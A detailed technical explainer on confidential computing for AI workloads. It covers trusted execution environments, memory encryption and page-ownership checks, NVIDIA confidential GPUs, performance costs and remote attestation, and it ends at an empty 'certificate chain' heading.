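# Confidential computing and attestation for AI workloads, and the concentration of control they create

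## What confidential computing is, and whom it asks the user to trust

Confidential computing is a way of running software so that the people who operate the computer should be unable to read or alter what it is processing. A supporting processor sets up a hardware-protected zone, the trusted execution environment (TEE), and blocks the rest of the machine, including its operating system, from the zone's memory. Confidential computing is mainly used on rented servers, where the cloud company could otherwise access a customer's data. AI companies use it to keep users' prompts private and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

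The standard definition of confidential computing, from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), is the protection of data in use through computation in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The paper comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel helped to found in 2019. A few chip makers, chiefly Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA, supply the technology, and most customers use it through cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

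### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Disk encryption protects data at rest, which are stored on a disk, and protocols such as TLS, which secures web traffic, protect data in transit across a network. Data in use, which are held in memory while a processor works on them, are harder to protect. An ordinary program has to decrypt values before it can add or compare them, and the decrypted values stay in memory until the work is done. A rented server's memory belongs to the cloud company, which uses a control program called a hypervisor to divide each physical server into virtual machines, software imitations of a complete computer. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, noted in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a provider can normally read the memory of these virtual machines without restriction.

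AI inference, the running of a trained model to produce an answer, has the same weakness. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains why. A model turns an input into an output through a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, that combine the numbers of the input with the weights. Each operation needs the actual values of both and produces the actual result. The prompt, the weights and the answer are therefore all unencrypted in memory while the model runs.

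Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting them, would in principle protect data during processing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of inference when the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. By itself, it also doesn't ensure that the server performed the right operations on the encrypted data.

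A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the processor work on unencrypted data but confines that data to a protected zone, usually by encrypting whatever the zone writes to the memory chips. The Confidential Computing Consortium says every TEE should provide some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data inside, or change the code. Keeping the code secret is optional. ANSSI points out that the processor must start from an unencrypted program, so any secret written into that program would be readable before the protection begins.

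Attestation is a hardware-signed report that identifies the chip a TEE runs on and the code it is running. A remote party checks this report before sending the TEE any secrets.

Without attestation, a customer who orders a protected machine cannot withhold data from a badly configured or compromised one. A TEE without attestation therefore does not meet the definition in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), even though its memory protection still works.

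### What a hospital has to trust

In security engineering, the trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for a protection to hold. It comprises the hardware, firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and ordinary software in which a single fault could compromise the whole system's security. A component counts as "trusted" if the user has no defence against its failure, even if it is not trustworthy.

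Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. An AI company runs the model on a server it rents from a cloud provider. The hospital sends the records over an encrypted connection, and the AI company encrypts its disks.

Without a TEE on the server, the hospital depends on the processor's maker and on the host, meaning the physical server, its firmware and hypervisor, and the people who run it. Any administrator with enough privilege on the host can copy the records out of memory. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account can do the same, as can another customer of the same server who finds a way through the hypervisor. The hospital also depends on the AI company, whose software receives the records and whose staff can change that software.

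Suppose the AI company moves the same model into a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. The trusted computing base no longer includes the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, or the administrators who control them. It still includes the chip maker, with its processor, its firmware and the keys that sign attestation reports. It also includes all the software inside the virtual machine: the guest operating system, the program that runs the model, and every library they load. The AI company chose that software. If the software writes patient records to a log and sends the log elsewhere, the TEE will not stop it, because the hardware guards only against interference from outside. The hospital must either trust the AI company or find a way to examine the code and confirm through attestation that the server is running it.

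The user still has to trust the cloud provider, too. ANSSI found that providers often insert their own code into the protected machine, typically the firmware that starts it, which customers cannot control and often cannot review. Many customers also use the provider's databases, login systems and key storage. ANSSI judges that once those services handle their data, the trusted computing base is in effect the provider's entire environment, and most of the benefit of confidential computing is lost.

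### The three parties to AI inference

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give general names to the participants in such an arrangement. The hospital is the data owner, and it wants to hide the model's inputs and outputs from the other two. The AI company is the model owner, and it wants to hide the model's weights and architecture (the layout of its operations). The cloud provider is the service provider, and it wants to be able to assure the others that it can see neither the data nor the model.

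A service that runs in a TEE may protect the AI company's model but not its customers' data, or the reverse. In one common design, the provider decrypts the hospital's prompt when it arrives and then forwards it to the TEE. The provider can therefore read the patient records, although the model's weights stay hidden from it. To protect the records, the hospital's own computer has to encrypt them so that only the TEE can decrypt them.

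When a system does protect both, one program inside the TEE handles both secrets, and whoever writes or builds that program could make it leak either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all the parties to be able to audit its source code, and want a way to confirm that the running program matches the source.

### The product families

The products differ most in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects part of a single process in a kind of TEE called an enclave. The developer has to split an application into protected and unprotected parts, which is laborious but leaves little code to review. The blog Unmitigated Risk traces SGX to desktop computers, where film and software companies wanted to protect their material from the machine's owner; cloud companies adopted it later. Later designs from AMD, Intel and Arm protect a whole virtual machine. Existing applications run in them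 unchanged, but the trusted computing base then includes a complete operating system. AI services mostly need this second design because SGX does not support GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.

Some of the dates below are for product launches and others are for specifications. The first AMD server processors with SEV-SNP launched in 2021, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. The 2021 date for Arm, which licenses designs to other chip makers, refers to its first technical specifications. Grisenthwaite, Arm's chief architect, announced them in *Arm CCA will Put Confidential Compute in the Hands of Every Developer*.

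| Product family | Supplier | Year | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | Intel | 2015 | Part of one process (an enclave) |
| TDX | Intel | 2023 | A virtual machine |
| SEV-SNP | AMD | 2021 | A virtual machine |
| CCA | Arm | 2021 (specification) | A virtual machine |
| Nitro System | AWS | 2017 | Virtual machines on AWS servers |
| Nitro Enclaves | AWS | 2020 | A small, isolated virtual machine, despite the name |
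| Confidential GPUs (H100, then Blackwell) | NVIDIA | 2023 | One or more whole GPUs attached to a confidential virtual machine |

An NVIDIA confidential GPU needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV beside it, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A user of the GPU therefore trusts at least two chip makers.

Nitro is a different case because Amazon's cloud business, AWS, designs the protection, runs the servers and guards the building. AWS defines confidential computing as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to shield customers' code and data from outside access during processing, a definition that does not mention attestation. Its servers use its own hypervisor and security hardware, and it states that no mechanism exists for any person, however privileged, to log in to a host or read a customer's memory.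 In a presentation, AWS (2026) based this assurance on hardware, software and its terms of service. Nitro gives customers a real barrier against a rogue AWS engineer, but they still have to rely on AWS itself.

### Four kinds of attacker

ANSSI sorts the possible attackers by what they can reach.

- **Another tenant** rents space on the same physical server. Such a person can officially reach only their own virtual machine, but may exploit a flaw in the isolation between customers.
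- **A malicious administrator** controls the host's software, and can start, stop and modify workloads and read or write their memory. ANSSI's example is a rogue employee or partner.
- **A physical attacker** can touch the server, tap the wiring between its components and, with enough skill, extract secrets from the chip. ANSSI's example is a malicious cloud provider.
- **The manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain,** can copy the secret keys in the hardware. ANSSI includes anyone powerful enough to coerce the supplier.

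In ANSSI's view, ordinary virtual machines should already protect a customer from other tenants, and a TEE adds a second layer of protection. The industry built the technology to protect against malicious administrators, and ANSSI knows of no other hardware-based protection against them on the market. The chip vendors' threat models, which set out the attacks the vendors undertake to resist, exclude the other two attackers. ANSSI advises a customer who fears a targeted attack by the provider itself to change provider or use its own hardware under physical guard.

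AMD's design for SEV-SNP covers some physical attacks and excludes others. AMD (2020) said the design would resist an attacker who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere. It excluded attacks on the memory wiring while the machine is running, saying they are very complex and require considerable access and resources. In October 2025 university researchers carried out an attack of this type with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. Intel also kept its exclusion in *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the same research. A day earlier, Intel (2025) had stated that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection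 against tampering or replay of old data.

NVIDIA's stated aims go further. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers as a goal, on both the memory bus and the link between processor and GPU, and exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. The GPU encrypts what passes over that link. But data in the main processor's memory depend on Intel's or AMD's encryption, and neither company makes the same promise, so the hospital should plan on the weaker protection they offer.

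In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) objects to the exclusion of physical attacks, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The industry's own texts partly support him. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium said that a TEE should keep out the infrastructure's owner and anyone else with physical access, and it listed monitoring of memory wiring among the attacks a TEE should resist. By 2026 it was describing a responsibility shared with the physical security of the data centre. AMD can fairly reply that it published its exclusion in 2020. But a customer who has read only that the cloud provider "cannot see" the data would not guess that this promise depends on the provider's own locks and guards.

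The threat models cover only part of what a malicious administrator can do. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or its pattern of memory access, that lets an observer infer secrets without reading them. A comparison of threat models by Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, lists side channels in the processor's architecture as out of scope for TDX, SEV and CCA. Some of these attacks need only software on the host. AMD's *TDXRay* notice concerns a tool that tracks a protected machine's memory accesses in this way. It places the techniques outside the SEV-SNP threat model and leaves software developers to write code that resists them. The comparison by Bertani et al. also excludes denial of service against the customer, since whoever runs the host can always switch the machine off. ANSSI concludes that the technology makes attacks harder but is not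 secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

The hospital still has to find out who has physical charge of the server. Intel tells users to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says that owners can use certificates during attestation to show which machines are theirs. This requires the owner's cooperation. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation report does not in itself identify the operator, so a genuine chip with the right software can produce a valid report from a guarded data centre or a private garage.

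## How a running workload is isolated, on the processor and on the GPU

The processor isolates a confidential virtual machine with two separate mechanisms. It encrypts whatever the machine writes to the memory chips, which mainly protects against people who read the chips directly. It also checks the ownership of a page of memory before allowing access, which stops the host's software from damaging or swapping data that it cannot read.

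### Following one value to memory and back

Suppose the hospital's language model runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, and the program has to store a patient's blood type. When the machine started, a small security processor on the AMD chip generated an encryption key for it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) explains that AMD's and Intel's designs both give each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller applies that key to everything that passes between the processor and the machine's private memory, and the host's software never holds the key.

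The program writes the blood type to an address. The virtual machine's operating system has tables that translate this into a guest address, a position in the memory the virtual machine appears to have. The hypervisor has tables that translate the guest address into a real location in the server's memory chips. Both sets of tables map memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The guest operating system marks each page as private or shared, and the blood type goes to a private one. Before allowing the write, the processor checks that the real page belongs to this virtual machine.

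The value then sits unencrypted in the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip. To free space, the cache later passes the 64-byte line containing the value to the memory controller, which encrypts the line with the virtual machine's key and sends the ciphertext over the wiring to a memory module. For a later read, the processor repeats the ownership check, fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it on the way back into the cache. Anyone who taps the wiring finds only ciphertext, although someone able to look inside the processor chip could still read the blood type.

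### Checking who owns each page

AMD's first versions of SEV encrypted memory but had no ownership checks. A hostile hypervisor could not read the data, but it could overwrite the ciphertext with garbage, or save a copy and restore it later. It could also edit its translation tables so that a guest address pointed to a different page of the same virtual machine. The memory controller would decrypt whatever it found there, and the program would continue with the wrong data.

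SEV-SNP closes these routes with the reverse map table, which has an entry for each page of real memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. For example, if the entry for real page 812 reads "machine 7, guest page 50, accepted", the processor blocks any attempt by the hypervisor to write to that page and raises a fault. If the hypervisor edits its tables so that guest page 50 leads to real page 900, the entry for page 900 does not match, and machine 7's next access to guest page 50 fails.

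The hypervisor still has to manage the server's memory, so it can assign page 900 to machine 7 with a special instruction, which clears the page's "accepted" mark. Machine 7 must then accept the page before using it, and a properly written guest operating system never accepts two real pages for the same guest address. The protection therefore depends partly on software inside the virtual machine.

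The reverse map table stops the hypervisor from writing to private pages but not from reading them. The hypervisor sees ciphertext when it reads them, and AMD's more recent server processors have an option to hide that as well.

Intel's TDX puts a program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the virtual machines. Intel writes and signs the module, which runs in a special processor mode and in memory that the hypervisor cannot reach. The hypervisor chooses which pages to hand over, but only the module can assign them to a virtual machine. The module records the owner of every page, maintains the translation tables for private memory, and prevents a page from being assigned to two virtual machines.

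TDX hardware also tags each line of memory that belongs to a protected virtual machine. Host software that reads such a line gets a dummy value. If host software overwrites the line, the processor detects the mismatch when the virtual machine next reads it, and the virtual machine stops.

Arm's CCA has a similar design. The hardware checks a table of page ownership, and a small supervisory program manages the protected machines. In all these designs, the trusted computing base includes the components that do the checking, such as Intel's module or AMD's table and the firmware that sets it up.

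Ordinary devices, such as disks and network cards, are outside the protected zone and cannot read private pages. The virtual machine therefore encrypts outgoing data itself and copies the result to a shared page, where the device can read it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

"Protected memory" can mean three different things.

- **Confidentiality** means that an outsider cannot learn what the memory contains.
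- **Integrity** means that an outsider cannot change the contents without the change being blocked or detected.
- **Freshness** means that a read returns the latest value written to that address, and not an older one that someone has put back.

Freshness is easy to overlook because old data are genuine. Suppose the hospital's memory holds a patient's consent to research, and the patient withdraws it. An attacker who recorded the earlier ciphertext can put it back in the same place without decrypting or forging anything. The processor then decrypts it correctly, and the program reads the old consent as current.

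The ownership checks provide both integrity and freshness against the host's software, because a hypervisor that cannot write to a page cannot put old ciphertext into it. The checks do not protect against an interposer on the memory wiring, which can change data after it leaves the processor. The table compares the designs against both kinds of attacker and excludes side channels.

| Design | Against the host's software | Against an interposer on the memory wiring |
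|---|---|---|
| SGX as first sold (2015) | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness |
| SGX on large servers (from 2021) | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Limited confidentiality |
| SEV-SNP | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Limited confidentiality |
| TDX | Confidentiality, integrity, freshness | Limited confidentiality |

TDX has an optional mode that stores a short keyed checksum with each line of memory. The checksum catches crude changes, but an interposer can evade it by restoring an old line together with its old checksum.

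The original SGX provided all three properties because it kept a counter for every line of protected memory. The processor incremented the counter on each write and used it in both the encryption and a checksum, so an old copy of a line no longer matched the current count.

The counters take up too much space to keep on the processor chip. A virtual machine with 64 gigabytes of memory has about a billion 64-byte lines, so at eight bytes each, the counters would fill eight gigabytes. They have to go into ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too. SGX therefore protected the counters with further counters, in a tree whose root stayed on the chip. Reading a line from memory could require several more reads to check the counters above it in the tree.

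Intel at first kept the overhead tolerable by limiting the protected area to 128 megabytes, which is too small for even a modest language model. It later dropped the integrity tree on its large servers, which let SGX protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor. AMD and Intel also left out the tree when protecting whole virtual machines. This made the protection faster and allowed it to cover more memory, but removed a defence that matters only against the physical attackers whom their threat models exclude.

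### Why equal values give equal ciphertexts

Doing without counters also weakens confidentiality. SEV-SNP, TDX and the server version of SGX encrypt memory with AES-XTS or a close relative of it, a method that engineers first developed for disks. It works on blocks of 16 bytes. For a block *P* at a given address, the memory controller computes

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

Here *C* is the ciphertext, *E* is AES encryption under the virtual machine's key, and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. *T*, the tweak, is a number that depends only on the key and the address. It makes the same value encrypt differently at different addresses. The method is still deterministic because nothing in the formula changes with time, so writing the same value to the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

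A toy version with single digits shows the effect. Suppose the secret key is a scrambling table that turns the digits 0 to 9 into 7, 2, 9, 4, 0, 8, 1, 5, 3 and 6, in that order. Encryption adds the tweak to a digit, looks up the result in the table, and adds the tweak again, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The tweak is 3 for address A and 6 for address B.

| Write | Address | Value | After adding the tweak | After the lookup | Ciphertext |
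|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 7 | 5 | **8** |
| 2 | A | 9 | 2 | 9 | **2** |
| 3 | A | 4 | 7 | 5 | **8** |
| 4 | B | 4 | 0 | 7 | **3** |

An observer who knows neither the table nor the tweaks sees 8, 2, 8 at address A and learns that the value changed and then changed back. If the observer also finds out that the first value written was 4, they know the third was 4 too. They can't tell from the 3 at address B how the value there relates to the others.

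An observer learns little from 16-byte blocks whose data never repeat. But if a block holds a yes-or-no flag, a small counter or one of a few possible results, the observer can build a dictionary of its ciphertexts. Programs that handle secret keys often pass through such predictable states, and the interposer attacks of 2025 exploited this. On AMD processors without the ciphertext-hiding option, the host's software can also watch for repeats, because it can read the ciphertext.

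Adding a write counter to the tweak would stop the repeats, but the processor would then have to store a counter for every line, which the vendors were trying to avoid.

### Bringing a GPU into the protected zone

A GPU has its own memory, which AMD's and Intel's ownership checks do not cover. It exchanges data with the processor over PCIe, the standard link for devices inside a server. Anyone who controls the host can interfere with that traffic, and PCIe analysers, which engineers routinely use, can record it. NVIDIA therefore had to build a second protected zone, on the GPU, and a secure channel connecting it to the one on the processor.

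The server's operator turns on confidential mode by setting a stored flag and resetting the GPU, which wipes its memory. As it restarts, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks access to it over the PCIe link.

The driver inside the confidential virtual machine must then check that the GPU is genuine and not software imitating one. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it, and the driver can check a signature against that certificate. The driver and the GPU next use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others can read their messages. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that an H100 and its driver derive from this secret, for different channels, directions and levels of privilege. The GPU accepts no ordinary programs until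 software in the virtual machine has checked the GPU's attestation report and marked the GPU as ready.

The driver encrypts a hospital prompt in private memory and copies the ciphertext to a bounce buffer, a shared area that both the processor and the GPU can reach. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks and decrypts it, and places the prompt in the protected region. The answer takes the reverse route, and copy engines encrypt everything they move from the protected region to shared memory. Once a compute engine has used the protected region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside that region causes a fault.

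This channel provides confidentiality, integrity and freshness for the data it carries, even against an interposer on the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it uses AES-GCM, which combines the key with a number that changes for every message, so two identical prompts give different ciphertexts. The sender attaches a tag computed from the ciphertext and the key, which lets the receiver detect any change. The receiver also keeps its own count of messages, and an old message fails the check because the count has since increased. Memory encryption cannot do this with as little overhead. Messages on a channel arrive in order, so each end needs only one running count, whereas a processor may read any of a billion lines of memory at any moment.

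A key cannot be used safely forever because the supply of message numbers is finite. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but NVIDIA (2025) stated in release notes from the same month that replacement did not yet work on Blackwell GPUs or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. In that Hopper mode, an application would crash once the numbers ran out, and NVIDIA's remedy was to restart the virtual machine.

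### Closing the side doors

Administrators can normally also access a GPU by reading and setting its control registers, using a management controller that works even when the server's operating system is down, or attaching a hardware debugger to test pins. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the hardware debugging port and limits the management controller to general information about the card's health. It also switches off the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Developers who need the counters can choose a separate development mode, which the attestation report discloses.

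Gu and colleagues tested the barrier around the control registers on an H100 by reading all 16 megabytes of the register space, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still returned a value. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the card, but it has not published what each one does. The result supports NVIDIA's account of the barrier but does not prove that the open registers are harmless.

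The same researchers traced six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found that NVIDIA had not protected all of it. The driver encrypts each management command but leaves the surrounding bookkeeping data readable in shared memory, so the host can see when commands pass and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The host can also infer the size of large transfers from how long they take. The GPU's security engine can decrypt but not encrypt, so it sends its "task finished" signals unprotected.

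None of these gaps exposed a prompt or a model weight. However, Gu and colleagues could not follow the path that matters most for AI, because the part of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on GPUs, that moves user data and launches programs is closed-source. They could only infer from the keys the software requests what it probably encrypts.

### Links between GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 do not encrypt this data. In their multi-GPU mode, one confidential virtual machine is given all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. This keeps other customers off the links, and traffic to the processor remains encrypted, but someone who could tap the NVLink connections or the switches would see the data. Gu and colleagues, citing an NVIDIA presentation, report that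 the company left NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve performance.

The Blackwell generation added encryption to NVLink. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these GPUs have dedicated hardware that encrypts at nearly the full speed of the link. Customers got the feature later than the chips. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 still listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, and a user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working with encrypted links on a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends a single protected zone across 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

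A newer standard called TDISP should eventually make the bounce buffers unnecessary. It lets a virtual machine give a verified GPU access to its private memory, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. The processor, the GPU and the system software must all support it. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication only in February 2026, and that NVIDIA's drivers still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell at that point.

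### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

Published accounts differ on whether GPU memory inside the protected region is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that data and weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control who may read the memory but leave its contents unencrypted.

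Jain and colleagues are right about the H100, whose memory NVIDIA's engineers deliberately left unencrypted. The engineers considered the memory chips safe from common physical tools because they sit in the same package as the GPU, with no slot or exposed wiring where an interposer could go. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes as a sophisticated physical attack. Gu and colleagues say such an attempt would probably destroy the chip. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU use it at full speed.

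Blackwell is a family of products, which may explain some of the confusion. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. Those chips sit separately on the card's circuit board, where someone could reach the wiring. The entries for the B200 and Hopper cover encrypted transfers to the processor but don't include any encryption of the GPU's memory. The B200's memory is inside the package, like the H100's, so it is very probably unencrypted too.

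Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test any security property, so their statement is weak evidence against this. They also write that the TDX hardware detects replayed memory, but Intel itself says it does not when the attacker has access to the memory wiring. NVIDIA describes GPU memory on Vera Rubin as protected, which could mean either access control or encryption.

Against an interposer, a model's weights can therefore be safer in the GPU's unencrypted memory than in the processor's encrypted memory. Their safety depends on whether an attacker can reach the memory's wiring and whether the encryption on it uses counters.

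### What the protection costs in speed

Four sets of measurements from 2026 compare language models running with and without protection. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented an H100 machine in Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) used an H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100, for *ENCLAVEX*. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested a server with eight B200s. NVIDIA published its own results for the newer B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. All four used Intel processors with TDX, so they do not measure how much performance the same GPUs would lose with an AMD processor.

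Throughput in the table is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the system produces per second. "In" and "out" are the lengths of the prompt and the answer in tokens.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
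| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | Batches of 1 to 64; 128 in, 128 out | Reported as 62.8% to 35.0%; probably 39% to 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once; 1,024 in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once; 1,024 in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
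| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once; 1,024 in, 256 out | 14% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, adapted software | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 requests at once; 1,024 or 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Some of these percentages differ from the published ones because the table divides by the normal result, which gives the share of capacity that a customer loses. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, confidential result. Schambach and colleagues seem to have done the same. At the largest batch size they found that each token took 35.2% longer, which implies that throughput fell by about 26%, not 35%. NVIDIA's headline figure, 98% of normal performance, comes from the favourable end of its range.

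The performance loss ranges from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mainly on communication between the GPU and the processor or other GPUs. Once the data are in the protected region, the GPU computes on them unencrypted at its usual speed.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown to how the processor submits work to the GPU. A model's calculations consist of many small GPU programs, called kernels, which the processor normally submits one by one. Submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because each request crosses the encrypted command channel. They also built a test program that imitates a model producing one token for each of eight users, a step that takes about 181 submissions. Protection increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a single unit,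 called a CUDA graph, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

Their rule of thumb estimates the delay by multiplying the number of submissions by 12 microseconds. In their own test, this gives 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured delay was 3.7 milliseconds, so 12 microseconds is best treated as a minimum, as they advise. Their explanation still holds up well, because the delay almost disappeared when the separate submissions were removed.

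The loss of 34% to 39% on a single B200 had a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the copy has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the standard version of the serving program SGLang waited for it to finish. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57% at the heaviest load. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and made other changes, the loss fell below 1% in their main single-GPU test, which used a larger model. NVIDIA made similar changes before running its benchmark.

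This may also explain the poor results on the H200. Schambach and colleagues used serving software from early 2025, a small model and short texts, and their losses shrank as the batches grew. A fixed delay per step would produce this pattern, because a larger batch spreads the delay over more tokens. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues, who tested the H100, isolated the cause, so the gap between the H100 and Blackwell results cannot be attributed to the chips alone.

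NVLink encryption slows transfers between GPUs, and better software can reduce the slowdown but not remove it. Asad and Grunseid measured bandwidth losses of 11% to 18% on direct transfers between B200s, and the delay for a very small transfer rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They report a 10% loss for the joint operations that models use, but their bandwidth figures give losses of 13% and 16%.

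How much of this slowdown a user notices depends on how often the GPUs must exchange data. Processing a prompt requires large exchanges, but generating each token of the answer requires only small ones, so the overall slowdown is smaller for long answers. MiniMax-M2.7 therefore lost 14% of its speed with 256-token answers but only about 3% with 2,048-token answers. Running it on four GPUs instead of eight halved the latter loss to 1.5%, at 94% of the eight-GPU speed. Training requires constant exchange, and each step took 11% to 24% longer.

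Moving data from the processor is also slow. When NVIDIA introduced the H100's confidential mode in 2023, encrypted transfers between processor and GPU ran at about 4 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid reached about 10 on the B200, with a single processor core doing the encryption for each GPU. Slow transfers matter little once a model's weights are loaded, but they slow down a service that often swaps models or keeps part of a model in the processor's memory.

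An average figure is a poor guide to capacity for the hospital's AI company. Wang and colleagues found that the larger of their two models reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection on, while the unprotected system kept improving up to about 40. Waiting times can rise sharply near such a limit. The team suggests reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for a similar single-H100 service, then testing with the service's own traffic. On Blackwell, with adapted software and long answers, a few per cent more may be enough.

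## How attestation works, step by step

Memory protection helps the hospital only if its model is running inside a TEE. An ordinary server can be made to look like a TEE from outside. Attestation lets the hospital's computer tell the two apart by checking the processor's signed report before sending anything secret.

### The roles

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation, defining roles and messages but no protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as an "informational" document.

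| Term | Meaning | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system whose state is in question | The confidential virtual machine and its processor |
| Evidence | The claims that the attester produces about itself | The attestation report |
| Endorser | A party that vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | Intel, through its certificates |
| Reference values | The values that acceptable evidence should match | The expected hashes of the virtual machine's software, from the AI company |
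| Verifier | The party that judges the evidence | The hospital's computer, or an outside service |
| Relying party | The party that acts on the verdict | The hospital, which decides whether to send its records |

One party can have several roles. If the verifier is a separate service, the relying party can forward the evidence to it, much as an employer orders a background check on an applicant. Or the attester can get a verdict from the verifier first and show it to many relying parties, like a passport. In both cases, the relying party must also trust the verifier.

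### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose the hospital has stored an encrypted file of patient records on the AI company's server and keeps the decryption key on its own computer. The server has an Intel processor with TDX. The steps below are adapted from *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), in which the security firm CENSUS studied a Google Cloud machine with TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

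1. The hospital's computer (the client) picks a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for the connection. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key in a certificate.
3. The virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report and supplies 64 bytes for the report to carry. These hold the nonce and a hash of the certificate. The module adds the measurements and the firmware version.
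4. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs outside the virtual machine in an SGX enclave, signs the report with the machine's attestation key.
5. The virtual machine sends the signed report and the certificate to the client.
6. The client checks the report.
7. If the report passes, the client opens an encrypted connection, confirms that the server is using the same certificate, and sends the decryption key.

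The signature covers the measurements, the nonce and the certificate's hash together. It therefore ties the code to this request and this connection.

Step 4 is necessary because only the machine that produced the TDX module's original report can check it. *SoK*, by Sardar, Fossati and Frost, criticises *RFC 9334* for leaving such local attestation out of its scope, which means the RFC's vocabulary cannot fully describe Intel's method. AMD's design needs no quoting enclave because the chip's security processor signs the report itself.

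### The certificate chain

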